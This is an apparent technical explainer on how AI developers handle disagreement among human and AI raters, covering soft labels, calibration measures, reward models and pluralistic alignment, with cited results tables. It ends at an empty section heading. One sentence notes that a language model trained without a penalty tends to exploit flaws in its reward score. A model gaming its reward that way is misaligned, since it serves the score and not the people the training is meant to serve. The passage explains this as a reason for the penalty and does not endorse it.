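# Modelling Disagreement Distributions versus Conditioning on a Declared Value

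## Contested labels and two ways to model them

A label is contested when competent raters disagree on it for reasons other than carelessness. A rater is anyone who labels or compares texts, usually for pay. Contested labels occur wherever AI developers ask people to judge language, such as whether a joke is hateful, whether a piece of medical advice is dangerous, or which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments in bulk to train models that judge texts automatically, so someone has to decide what a model should learn when raters disagree about an item.

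Traditionally, researchers keep the majority's label and drop the rest. One alternative is to train a model to predict how raters would split on a prompt, for example that 34% would call it unsafe. The other is to give the model a written value or policy along with the prompt and have it predict the label that follows from that value or policy.

### What the labels train

Much of this labelling goes into reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to pick among its outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one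 that returns a single number r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b on prompt x depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A further round of training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model would tend to exploit flaws in the score.

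The training data contains less information than the raters' opinions. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same name), raters in Anthropic's early work marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one response, and the researchers then reduced each mark to a win or loss. Many teams new to the method skip human raters and use AI feedback.

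A safety classifier, or guardrail, checks whether a prompt or response is harmful or breaks a policy. It learns from texts with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Here too, AI raters often label the texts in place of people, and they also disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Any two models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of the items.

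### What a majority vote discards

When 100 raters label a prompt, a majority vote produces the same label from a 51–49 split as from a 99–1 split. It also discards who dissented and whether the same people dissent together on other items.

Often nobody can recover this information later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that major public preference datasets either had one rater per item or merged several raters' answers into one consensus label. NVIDIA originally released only the mean of five raters' scores in its HelpSteer2 dataset and added the individual answers in a later update.

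Majority voting reduces error if every item has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently. If each of five raters is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But the assumption that every item has a right answer is doubtful. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings, even on the seemingly factual task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank proposed calling such disagreement "human label variation" and argued that researchers should stop discarding it.

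Some developers already train on the split among raters. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish whose training target, for each category of harm, is the percentage of raters who chose that category. An item's label distribution is the spread of raters' answers on it, and a label distribution used as a training target is a soft label. The project still applies a cut-off in evaluation, where a text counts as belonging to a category only if at least 60% of raters put it there.

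### Why raters disagree

Whether the minority's labels are worth keeping depends on what caused them. Published taxonomies differ in detail, but the causes that matter most for choosing a remedy are mistakes, unclear instructions, taste and differing values.

Raters make mistakes when they misread the task, get tired or misclick. These mistakes are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that raters give inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Better training and feedback help, as does filtering out careless raters.

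Even careful people disagree when instructions are unclear. In an example from Oesterling and colleagues, a policy against "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks it. The developer has to rewrite the policy, because retraining the raters won't help. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) adds the related case of an item that lacks the information anyone would need to label it. Such an item has to be repaired or dropped.

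Much of the disagreement one would expect in preference data comes from taste. Two raters comparing correct answers may weigh concision or warmth differently without either making an error. Lambert objects in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that a reward model compresses taste, the rater's culture and the influence of the labelling interface into a single number.

Researchers disagree about what to do when labels differ because raters hold different values. Harvey and colleagues, whose scheme is based on 132 publications and ten interviews, list better instructions as the remedy for labels that depend on a rater's beliefs. Oesterling and colleagues call for deliberation about how to accommodate the different views. This disagreement is larger than it looks, because tighter instructions end a dispute about values only by picking a side. Oesterling and colleagues partly concede that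 the distinction between vagueness and values is unstable. For example, a policy that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and anyone who clarifies it must choose whose understanding of those words counts.

Misdiagnosing disagreement also harms raters. In a study that Harvey and colleagues cite, managers often treated all low agreement as error, rejected large amounts of work and refused to pay for it. Low agreement on that scale is more likely to come from unclear instructions or items that cannot be labelled.

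The raters behind *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, reviewed their own disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had given identical answers on 34 to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Agreement was at least 72% on every question once the project corrected errors and also counted answers that the raters accepted as equally right. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings that each side recognised as valid. Xu and colleagues report a count in which pure error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements in preference data.

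People do not always report their own reasons reliably, so Oesterling and colleagues tried to infer the reasons from the labels. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations for safety. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts that rater's "unsafe" labels from factual features such as "the model changes the subject". They then compared those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge only the model's response. Others objected when the model dodged a harmful remark without contradicting it, or asked a friendly follow-up question. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these cases to unclear policy, but they could as easily be attributed to values, since a clearer policy may not change the mind of someone who thinks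 that letting a remark pass amounts to accepting it.

The researchers also applied the method to demographic groups. For most groups, it found some conversations that the group called unsafe and the overall majority called safe, a difference that a majority vote erases. Millennial raters, for instance, were less willing than older ones to accept a response that answered a flat-earth claim kindly and then changed the subject. The comparison counts dissent in only one direction, so it would miss a group that found the majority too strict. The rules are also approximate. They were right 71 to 83% of the time on the AI raters' labels, where the researchers first tested the method. The researchers claim no causal link between demographics and values, and they warn against using the group patterns to predict individuals.

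### Inviting judgment or prescribing it

How much raters' labels differ depends partly on what the developer asks for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labelling, which invites raters to use their own judgment, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

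| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the last row, raters who knew that a standard existed, but had only a brief definition of it, agreed no better than raters who went by their feelings. Detailed guidelines did raise agreement, though some disagreement remained. The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people could apply the guidelines in much the same way, which is not evidence that the guidelines are right.

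Röttger and colleagues think neither method is inherently better. A researcher who wants to map beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. They object to datasets that aim at neither. Good descriptive labelling is expensive because a representative sample takes dozens or hundreds of raters per item, and it doesn't separate rater error from honest disagreement. Prescriptive labelling requires someone to choose which belief the labels should follow, and that person may ignore minority views, but the choice is written down, so others can challenge it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each label, so labels can't be traced back to the rules behind them.

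A cheaper way to get a policy's verdicts is to ask raters about the facts and apply the rule mechanically. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented rules such as a dress code and a school meal policy. Some raters saw the rule and said whether an item broke it. Others only said whether the features that the rule forbids were present, and the researchers inferred violations from their answers. The mechanical method produced more violations in all four settings, each with 2,000 items and 20 raters per item in each condition. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Models trained on the mechanical labels also over-predicted violations. A developer who wants labels that follow from a policy therefore has to ask raters whether items break that policy.

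### The two responses as probabilities

Let x be the item and y the label. Predicting the split means estimating the label distribution P(y|x), the share of raters who give each label to x. A developer who knows the raters' demographics can also estimate P(y|x, demographics). The alternative is to estimate P(y|x,v), where v is a declared value, meaning a value, principle or policy that is stated in words and given to the model as input. In the hate speech experiment, the labels from raters who went by their feelings are samples from P(y|x), and the labels from raters with detailed guidelines are samples from P(y|x,v), with the guidelines as v.

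A sum over values connects the two quantities:

P(y|x) = Σ_v P(v) P(y|x,v)

P(v) is the share of raters who hold v. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, state the same identity for demographic groups, and their conditions also apply here. Each rater must fall into exactly one category, so v has to stand for a person's whole outlook. Otherwise, someone who values both free speech and courtesy would be counted twice. The weights can stay the same across items only if every item goes to the same mix of raters. P(y|x,v) must also describe what holders of v actually say. A company policy that no rater personally holds has zero weight in the sum, but a safety classifier can still apply it.

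Anyone who knows the terms on the right can compute the left side, but cannot recover those terms from the left side alone, as two invented prompts show. Of 100 raters, 70 hold value A and 30 hold value B.

| Chance of saying "unsafe" | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who hold A (70) | 10% | 34% |
| Raters who hold B (30) | 90% | 34% |
| All raters | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34% | 34% |

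The two prompts have the same label distribution for different reasons. On prompt 1, raters disagree because their values differ. On prompt 2, values make no difference, and the cause might be vague wording or inattention. A majority vote labels both prompts "safe", which on prompt 1 overrides 27 of the 30 people who hold B. A model that predicts 34% "unsafe" for both prompts is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, but its output doesn't show that the causes differ. The cause matters when the mix of raters changes. With equal numbers holding A and B, the share saying "unsafe" rises to 50% on prompt 1 and stays at 34% on prompt 2.

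A reward model has the same limitation. If 34% of raters prefer response a to response b, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of about −0.66, whatever produced that split. In a case like prompt 1, fitting the model only to holders of A would give a gap of −2.2, and fitting it only to holders of B would give +2.2.

Ordinary agreement statistics do not distinguish the two prompts either, since two raters picked at random agree about 55% of the time on both. Asking the same person twice does. If the second answer is independent of the first, raters repeat themselves 82% of the time on prompt 1 and 55% of the time on prompt 2. Harvey and colleagues favour this kind of check for subjective tasks, but it is rare. They cite a count of 56 papers that report one, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

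A model can also predict the overall figure correctly while being wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% of people choose an option, and a model that predicts 20% and 80%. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. The model would fail a test of group calibration, which requires predictions to match frequencies within each group of raters or each value.

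### Three kinds of pluralism

Most of the names for these aims in the literature on AI and disagreement come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, which is the aim behind P(y|x). Somebody has to choose the population, and the model will express a harmful opinion as often as that population does. Reporting a distribution also differs from acting at random according to it. A safety classifier that reports 34% for prompt 1 is informative, but one that blocks the prompt at random 34% of the time would be useless. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

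Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully follows whichever perspective the user or developer specifies, as in P(y|x,v). Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a perspective described too broadly can turn into a stereotype. How much disagreement remains depends on v. A particular ethical framework may leave only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while "answer as people in this country would" preserves disagreement within the country.

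Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question together, which can create false balance if the range of "reasonable" answers is badly drawn. A single score or a verdict of "unsafe" cannot set out several positions, so the language model that writes the reply has to do this, though a reward model could score replies on how well they cover the range. Researchers have used Overton pluralism much less than the distributional and steerable aims. Among studies up to October 2026 that specify both an aim and the people whose views count, Wu and Bodhwani found 18 uses of the distributional aim, 16 of the steerable one and four of Overton pluralism.

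## Training on the full distribution of labels

The most direct way to estimate P(y|x) is to collect several labels per item and train a model to reproduce their shares, known as soft labels. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). The task has little to do with safety, but its ChaosNLI dataset has 100 raters per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses that dataset to compare soft labels with a free substitute and to measure how many raters soft labels need.

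### From votes to a training target

Suppose that 62 of 100 raters label a pair of sentences "entailment", 25 "neutral" and 13 "contradiction". Ordinary training turns these votes into the target (1, 0, 0), a hard label. Soft-label training divides the counts by 100 and uses (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). In both cases the model computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target h and the prediction p:

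KL(h ‖ p) = Σ_k h_k ln(h_k / p_k)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. With a hard label, it equals −ln p(majority label), the usual classification loss.

The two targets can move a model's predictions in opposite directions. If the model predicts 90/7/3, its hard-label loss is 0.11. Predicting the true split would raise that loss to 0.48, so training on the hard label pushes the model further towards 100% entailment. The soft-label loss is 0.28 for the 90/7/3 prediction and zero for the true split. Each training step on the soft label changes the raw scores in proportion to h − p, which lowers the score for entailment and raises the other two.

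### Calibration against the majority

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the model's top label. In each bin B_m it compares average confidence with accuracy, and it averages the gaps over all N predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, which normally means agreement with the majority label. This penalizes models that correctly predict disagreement on contested items. If 1,000 items all split 62/25/13 and a model predicts exactly this split every time, its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 62%. Its ECE is 0.38, while a model that puts 100% on the majority label has an ECE of 0.

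Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on part of ChaosNLI. They scored an imaginary classifier that outputs the raters' true shares, and its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier trained on single labels, scored better, at 0.14. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant and so softens or sharpens every prediction alike, reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. But its average distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. RoBERTa made fewer very bad predictions after scaling, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

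ECE against the majority is a sensible way to test whether a model's confidence matches how often its top label wins the vote, but it is the wrong measure for a model that is supposed to report how raters split. Scoring each prediction against one randomly chosen rater would remove the penalty, because 62% of raters in the example would agree with the model.

Researchers more often compare the prediction with the whole human distribution. KL divergence can serve as a test score as well as a training loss. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual shares. Entropy correlation measures how closely the entropy of the predictions tracks the entropy of the raters' labels across items. Entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, is 0 bits for a unanimous item and 1.58 bits for an even three-way split. A high correlation means that the model's predictions tend to be more spread out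 on the items that divide people more. The table shows these quantities for the example, where the raters' labels have an entropy of 1.31 bits.

| Prediction for a 62/25/13 item | KL divergence | Brier score | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62/25/13 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 bits |
| 90/7/3 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.56 bits |
| 13/25/62 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.31 bits |

The last row shows the weakness of entropy correlation, since a model that swaps the two sides' shares still has the right entropy. The measure suits a developer who wants to send contested items to a human reviewer, but anyone who needs the shares themselves also has to check KL or the Brier score. None of these measures tests calibration within groups of raters.

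### Soft labels against a free substitute

Collecting many labels is expensive, and a standard trick called label smoothing produces soft targets from the majority label alone. It takes a fraction α of the probability away from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

t_k = (1 − α) · [1 if k is the majority label, otherwise 0] + α/K

With three labels and α = 0.3, label smoothing gives every item a target of 80/10/10, whether its raters agreed or split. If smoothing worked as well as real label distributions, nobody would need to pay for extra raters.

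Kohli tested this on 3,113 ChaosNLI items, using 2,179 for training, 467 for tuning and 467 for testing. The model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text classifier with 86 million parameters, already trained on the task with hard labels. The figures are averages over five training runs. Lower is better for ECE, KL and Brier.

| Training target | Accuracy | ECE against majority | KL | Brier | Entropy correlation |
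|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.199 | 0.109 | 0.489 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.098 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.103 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.643 |

A developer who looked only at ECE would pick the model trained on majority labels, which is the worst of the five on KL and Brier. The small differences in accuracy between soft labels and the alternatives are not statistically significant.

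Smoothing helped with the shares. At best, it closed more than half the KL gap between majority labels and soft labels, because any softening brings an overconfident model closer to a divided group of raters. It did not improve entropy correlation, which stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 at all five strengths Kohli tried, because all smoothed targets have the same entropy and so contain no information about which items are contested.

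The drawback appears when the test items are split into thirds by how much raters disagreed. With smoothing at α = 0.3, the KL divergence was 0.177 in every third. With soft labels, it was 0.121 on the clearest and middle thirds and 0.167 on the most contested. Heavy smoothing (α = 0.5) beat soft labels on the most contested third, at 0.143, but its KL divergence on the clearest third was more than twice theirs.

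The KL column favours soft labels because they train the model on the same KL divergence that later scores it, but none of the models trained on the Brier score or entropy correlation. To test whether the model had merely learned the habits of these particular 100 people, Kohli trained on 80 raters and tested against the other 20. Entropy correlation was 0.577 for soft labels and at most 0.417 for smoothing. Smoothing still did worse with temperature scaling, and the gap was wider with a larger RoBERTa model.

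The choice of items is a more serious limitation. ChaosNLI consists of items on which no more than three of the original five raters agreed, so it contains far more disagreement than ordinary data. Where raters nearly all agree, soft and hard labels are almost the same, and Kohli accepts that hard labels may be enough.

Studies of soft labels are also often confounded because the extra raters correct wrong majority labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of soft labels from the effect of these corrections, using images of handwritten and synthetic digits. They collected about six new labels per image, which changed the majority label on roughly 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the synthetic ones. They then compared soft labels with the new majority labels. Soft labels still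 improved accuracy somewhat, but their larger benefits were better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs.

### How many raters an item needs

Kohli next retrained the model on soft labels from random subsets of the raters. Switching from majority labels to soft labels based on all raters had improved the model, and the table gives the share of that improvement obtained with each number of raters. The last two columns come from a check on 990 chatbot conversations from the DICES safety dataset. At least 58 raters judged each conversation as safe or unsafe.

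| Raters per item | ChaosNLI: KL | ChaosNLI: entropy correlation | DICES: KL | DICES: entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

On ChaosNLI, KL gains level off at about 10 raters, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. KL depends mostly on the share of the largest group, which a few raters are enough to estimate roughly, but entropy also depends on the smaller groups. Three raters drawn at random for an item with a 62/25/13 label split will all agree about 26% of the time, which makes a contested item look unanimous. Kohli found that the entropy of three raters' labels correlates at only 0.44 with that of all 100 raters' labels, rising to 0.74 with 10 raters and 0.85 with 20.

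On DICES, training on all the raters cut KL from 0.323 to 0.054 and raised entropy correlation from 0.440 to 0.771. Kohli calls this check exploratory. DICES differs from ChaosNLI in several ways at once, including having two labels instead of three and a large majority of "unsafe" conversations. Kohli also didn't run the full smoothing comparison on DICES, so it remains open whether smoothing would do better on safety data.

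These numbers somewhat overstate how well small budgets work. Kohli always used all 100 raters on the tuning items used to decide when to stop training, which a project with five raters per item could not do. The experiment also held the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a developer with money for 10,000 labels should buy ten for each of 1,000 items or two for each of 5,000.

Adding a small constant to each label's count before computing the shares can partly make up for missing raters. It keeps a label that nobody happened to choose from getting a target of zero. With a constant of one third, three votes for entailment give a target of 83/8/8 instead of 100/0/0. Unlike label smoothing, this method keeps the differences between items. With 10 raters, it brought KL to 0.137, close to the 0.136 the same model reached with 100, but it didn't significantly improve entropy correlation.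 Larger constants made results worse when there were only three raters.

### Working with three to five raters

Most datasets have three to five raters per item. Kohli's results suggest that, with this many raters, soft labels should bring a model's predictions much closer to the share of raters who chose each label, but only partly teach it to recognise contested items. Experiments on real datasets with this many raters per item gave less consistent results.

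In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) trained classifiers on three datasets in which raters marked the moral concerns or human values expressed in a text. They compared a RoBERTa model trained on soft labels with the average of five RoBERTa models trained on majority votes. Soft labels raised entropy correlation from 0.16 to 0.25 on arguments, from 0.29 to 0.41 on Reddit posts and from 0.51 to 0.54 on tweets. But on the Reddit posts, the soft-label model was often unsure even where raters agreed. Its agreement with the majority label was slightly lower on all three datasets.

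The low correlations don't necessarily mean the models were poor. The reference distributions in these tests also come from a handful of raters, so even a model that predicted the whole population's views exactly would appear to make mistakes. For this reason, Baan and colleagues recommend collecting many labels per item, at least for a small test set.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, obtained a weaker result on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that three to five raters sorted into 28 emotions. They trained only the final layer of a RoBERTa model. With three standard methods, training on soft labels left predictions slightly further from the raters' distribution than training on majority labels did (a distance of 0.53 to 0.54, against 0.52). Temperature scaling then sharpened the soft-label predictions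 and reduced the distance to 0.47 or 0.48, which suggests that these models had been too unsure. With a fourth method, which averages over many sampled versions of the final layer, scaling cut ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but increased the distance from 0.490 to 0.528. Tuning a model for one kind of calibration therefore may not improve the other.

### Training on one vote at a time

A soft label doesn't have to enter the loss as a set of fractions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an image classifier on hard labels that changed during training. In one version, the program drew a new label for each image from the raters' distribution before every pass through the data. In another, it went through the actual votes in shuffled order, one per pass. A 62/25/13 item would then appear as "entailment" in about 62% of passes. The expected loss is

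E[−ln p_y] = −Σ_k h_k ln p_k

The cross-entropy between the human label distribution h and the model's predicted distribution p differs from KL(h ‖ p) only by the entropy of h, which the model can't affect. Training on sampled labels therefore has the same ideal solution as training on soft labels, but sampling adds noise to each training step, mostly on contested items.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many labels each, and scored predictions by cross-entropy against the full label distribution (the expected loss above, where lower is better). With all the votes, sampled labels scored 0.505 and soft labels 0.510, a difference well within chance, while majority labels scored 0.728. With five votes per image, sampled labels scored 0.560 and soft labels 0.586. With ten votes, training on the votes in order scored 0.537 and soft labels scored 0.579.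 Hard labels did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons with 5 to 50 votes.

The advantage with few raters is tentative. Each comparison uses only five training runs, too few for any single result to remain significant after correction for multiple testing, and the 12 comparisons are not independent. The sparse data were also drawn at random from a large pool of votes, whereas a real project with five raters might recruit an unusual group. The advantage may arise because five votes give a poor estimate of the true shares, and training on a soft label uses that same estimate in full at every step.

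The sampled labels have to keep changing during training. Keeping the same sampled label for 50 passes worsened the score from 0.503 to 0.669. A dataset with one rater per item is the extreme case, because the model trains on the same label for each item throughout.

The equivalence also applies to the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, so a developer who trains on every rater's choice separately keeps the split among raters without needing soft labels.

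The method may not transfer to models that write their answers as text. Falk and Lapesa trained one such model, Flan-T5, on every rater's labels as separate examples and then sampled 30 answers per item. On the Reddit posts, the entropy correlation was 0.07, compared with 0.35 for the same model trained on majority votes. On tweets it was close to zero. Separate labels helped only on the arguments.

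### Asking a language model how people would split

A large language model is trained on a lot of text about what people disagree on, so it might predict how raters would split without new labels from people. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2, where raters chose the better of two chatbot answers. They included the original labelling guidelines in the prompts and asked the models to consider why people might disagree.

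In about 95% of matched comparisons, asking the model for the percentage of raters who would choose a label predicted disagreement better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned small classifiers on thousands of items, each with several human labels. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual variance, a measure similar to entropy correlation.

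| What raters judged | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-V3 | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The small classifier did better on four of the five tasks, even though the last column reports the best of many combinations of model and prompt. The bottom row is the most relevant to reward models. The fine-tuned classifier could barely predict which preference pairs would divide raters, and the best prompted model was only slightly better. Because each pair had so few raters, some of the variance is due to chance, which no model could predict.

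Prompted models also did poorly on a separate set of highly contested items, where the minority's share was between a third and a half. On the chatbot answers, the best model missed the true share by an average of 18 percentage points, while answering "50%" every time would never miss by more than 17. The models had no information that every item in the set was contested, but they often predicted agreement that didn't exist.

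Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, did worse on these contested items than models trained on human preferences, losing 82% of comparisons. Forcing them to think for longer helped little. Step-by-step reasoning did help the models trained on preferences, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the other considered raters with different backgrounds. In effect, the reasoning models worked out what the guidelines imply, although they had been prompted to predict what people would say.

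The reasoning models belong to the DeepSeek-R1 family from early 2025, and current models may do better. In the experiment, however, increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more than predictions of disagreement.

### Predicting each rater and adding up

A model can also predict each rater's label separately and compute the distribution from those predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements competition, which tested both approaches. Fifteen teams competed on four datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. One task was to predict the label distribution, and the other was to predict a particular rater's label.

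The organisers dropped cross-entropy, the score used in earlier editions, partly because it can give odd results on contested items. A perfect prediction of a 62/25/13 split has a cross-entropy of 0.91, which looks worse than the 0.51 for a 60% prediction on a unanimous item. For most categories they now use Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. For rating scales they use Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale a prediction is off, so predicting 5 when raters said 6 is penalised less than predicting 1.

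The winning system, Opt-ICL, used a fine-tuned large language model with as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. On irony, its Manhattan distance was 0.42, so its estimate of the share of raters who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A simple baseline that gave every item the most common distribution in the training data was off by about 26 points. On the six-point sarcasm scale, Opt-ICL's Wasserstein distance was 0.75, compared with 1.17 for the baseline.

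All three top systems first predicted individual raters' labels. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that understanding raters' behaviour improves predictions of the distribution. Part of the advantage may simply come from knowing who the raters were. Most items had only about four to six raters, and the systems could use their identities, so a system could predict how those particular people would split without knowing how a wider population would. On irony, a system that ignored the raters and trained directly on Manhattan distance tied for first place, so the approach was not necessary for every task.

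Predicting individual raters' labels was also difficult. On irony, only the winner did significantly better than always guessing the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions about new raters.

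## Reward models that predict a spread of preferences

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the share p of choices that go to response a over response b determines the gap between their scores:

r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of choices go to a, the gap is 0.41, whatever caused the split. Three invented groups of raters all produce it.

| Raters | Choose a | Score gap | Change their answer if asked again | Would say "no preference" if they could |
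|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lean slightly towards a and pick it 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick a, 40% always pick b | 60% | 0.41 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick a, 80% see no difference and guess | 60% | 0.41 | 40% | 80% |

A developer would want to treat these groups differently. If everyone leans slightly towards a, the developer should choose a. If raters split into two firm camps, each camp may need its own answer. If most raters see no difference, the choice hardly matters.

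Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall share of choices each response receives. Asking some raters twice measures lasting disagreement, and letting raters abstain measures hidden ties. A developer generally needs both methods. The paper's simulations use 512 anonymous choices per question, while public preference datasets often have about four.

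### Hidden context

The argument that this matters for reward models comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater had. They prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. This is the average probability that raters choose a response over the alternatives:

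BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b P(a preferred to b), where A is the set of responses

Borda count gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers say whether they want to read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

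In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people value response 1 at 0.5 and response 2 at 1. The other 10% also value response 1 at 0.5, but they find response 2 offensive and value it at −10. On average, response 1 is worth 0.5 and response 2 is worth −0.1. But if each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, response 2 wins 56% of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks it higher.

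Adding a response that is nobody's favourite can also reverse the ranking. In another example from the same paper, half of the people value response 1 at 6 and response 2 at 1, and the other half value them at 3 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average and narrowly wins the direct comparison. If the data also include a third response that everyone values at 2, response 1 ranks first, because it beats the third response 86% of the time and response 2 beats it only 63% of the time.

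Average utility is not obviously the right standard either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. They also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are.

### What divides raters in preference data

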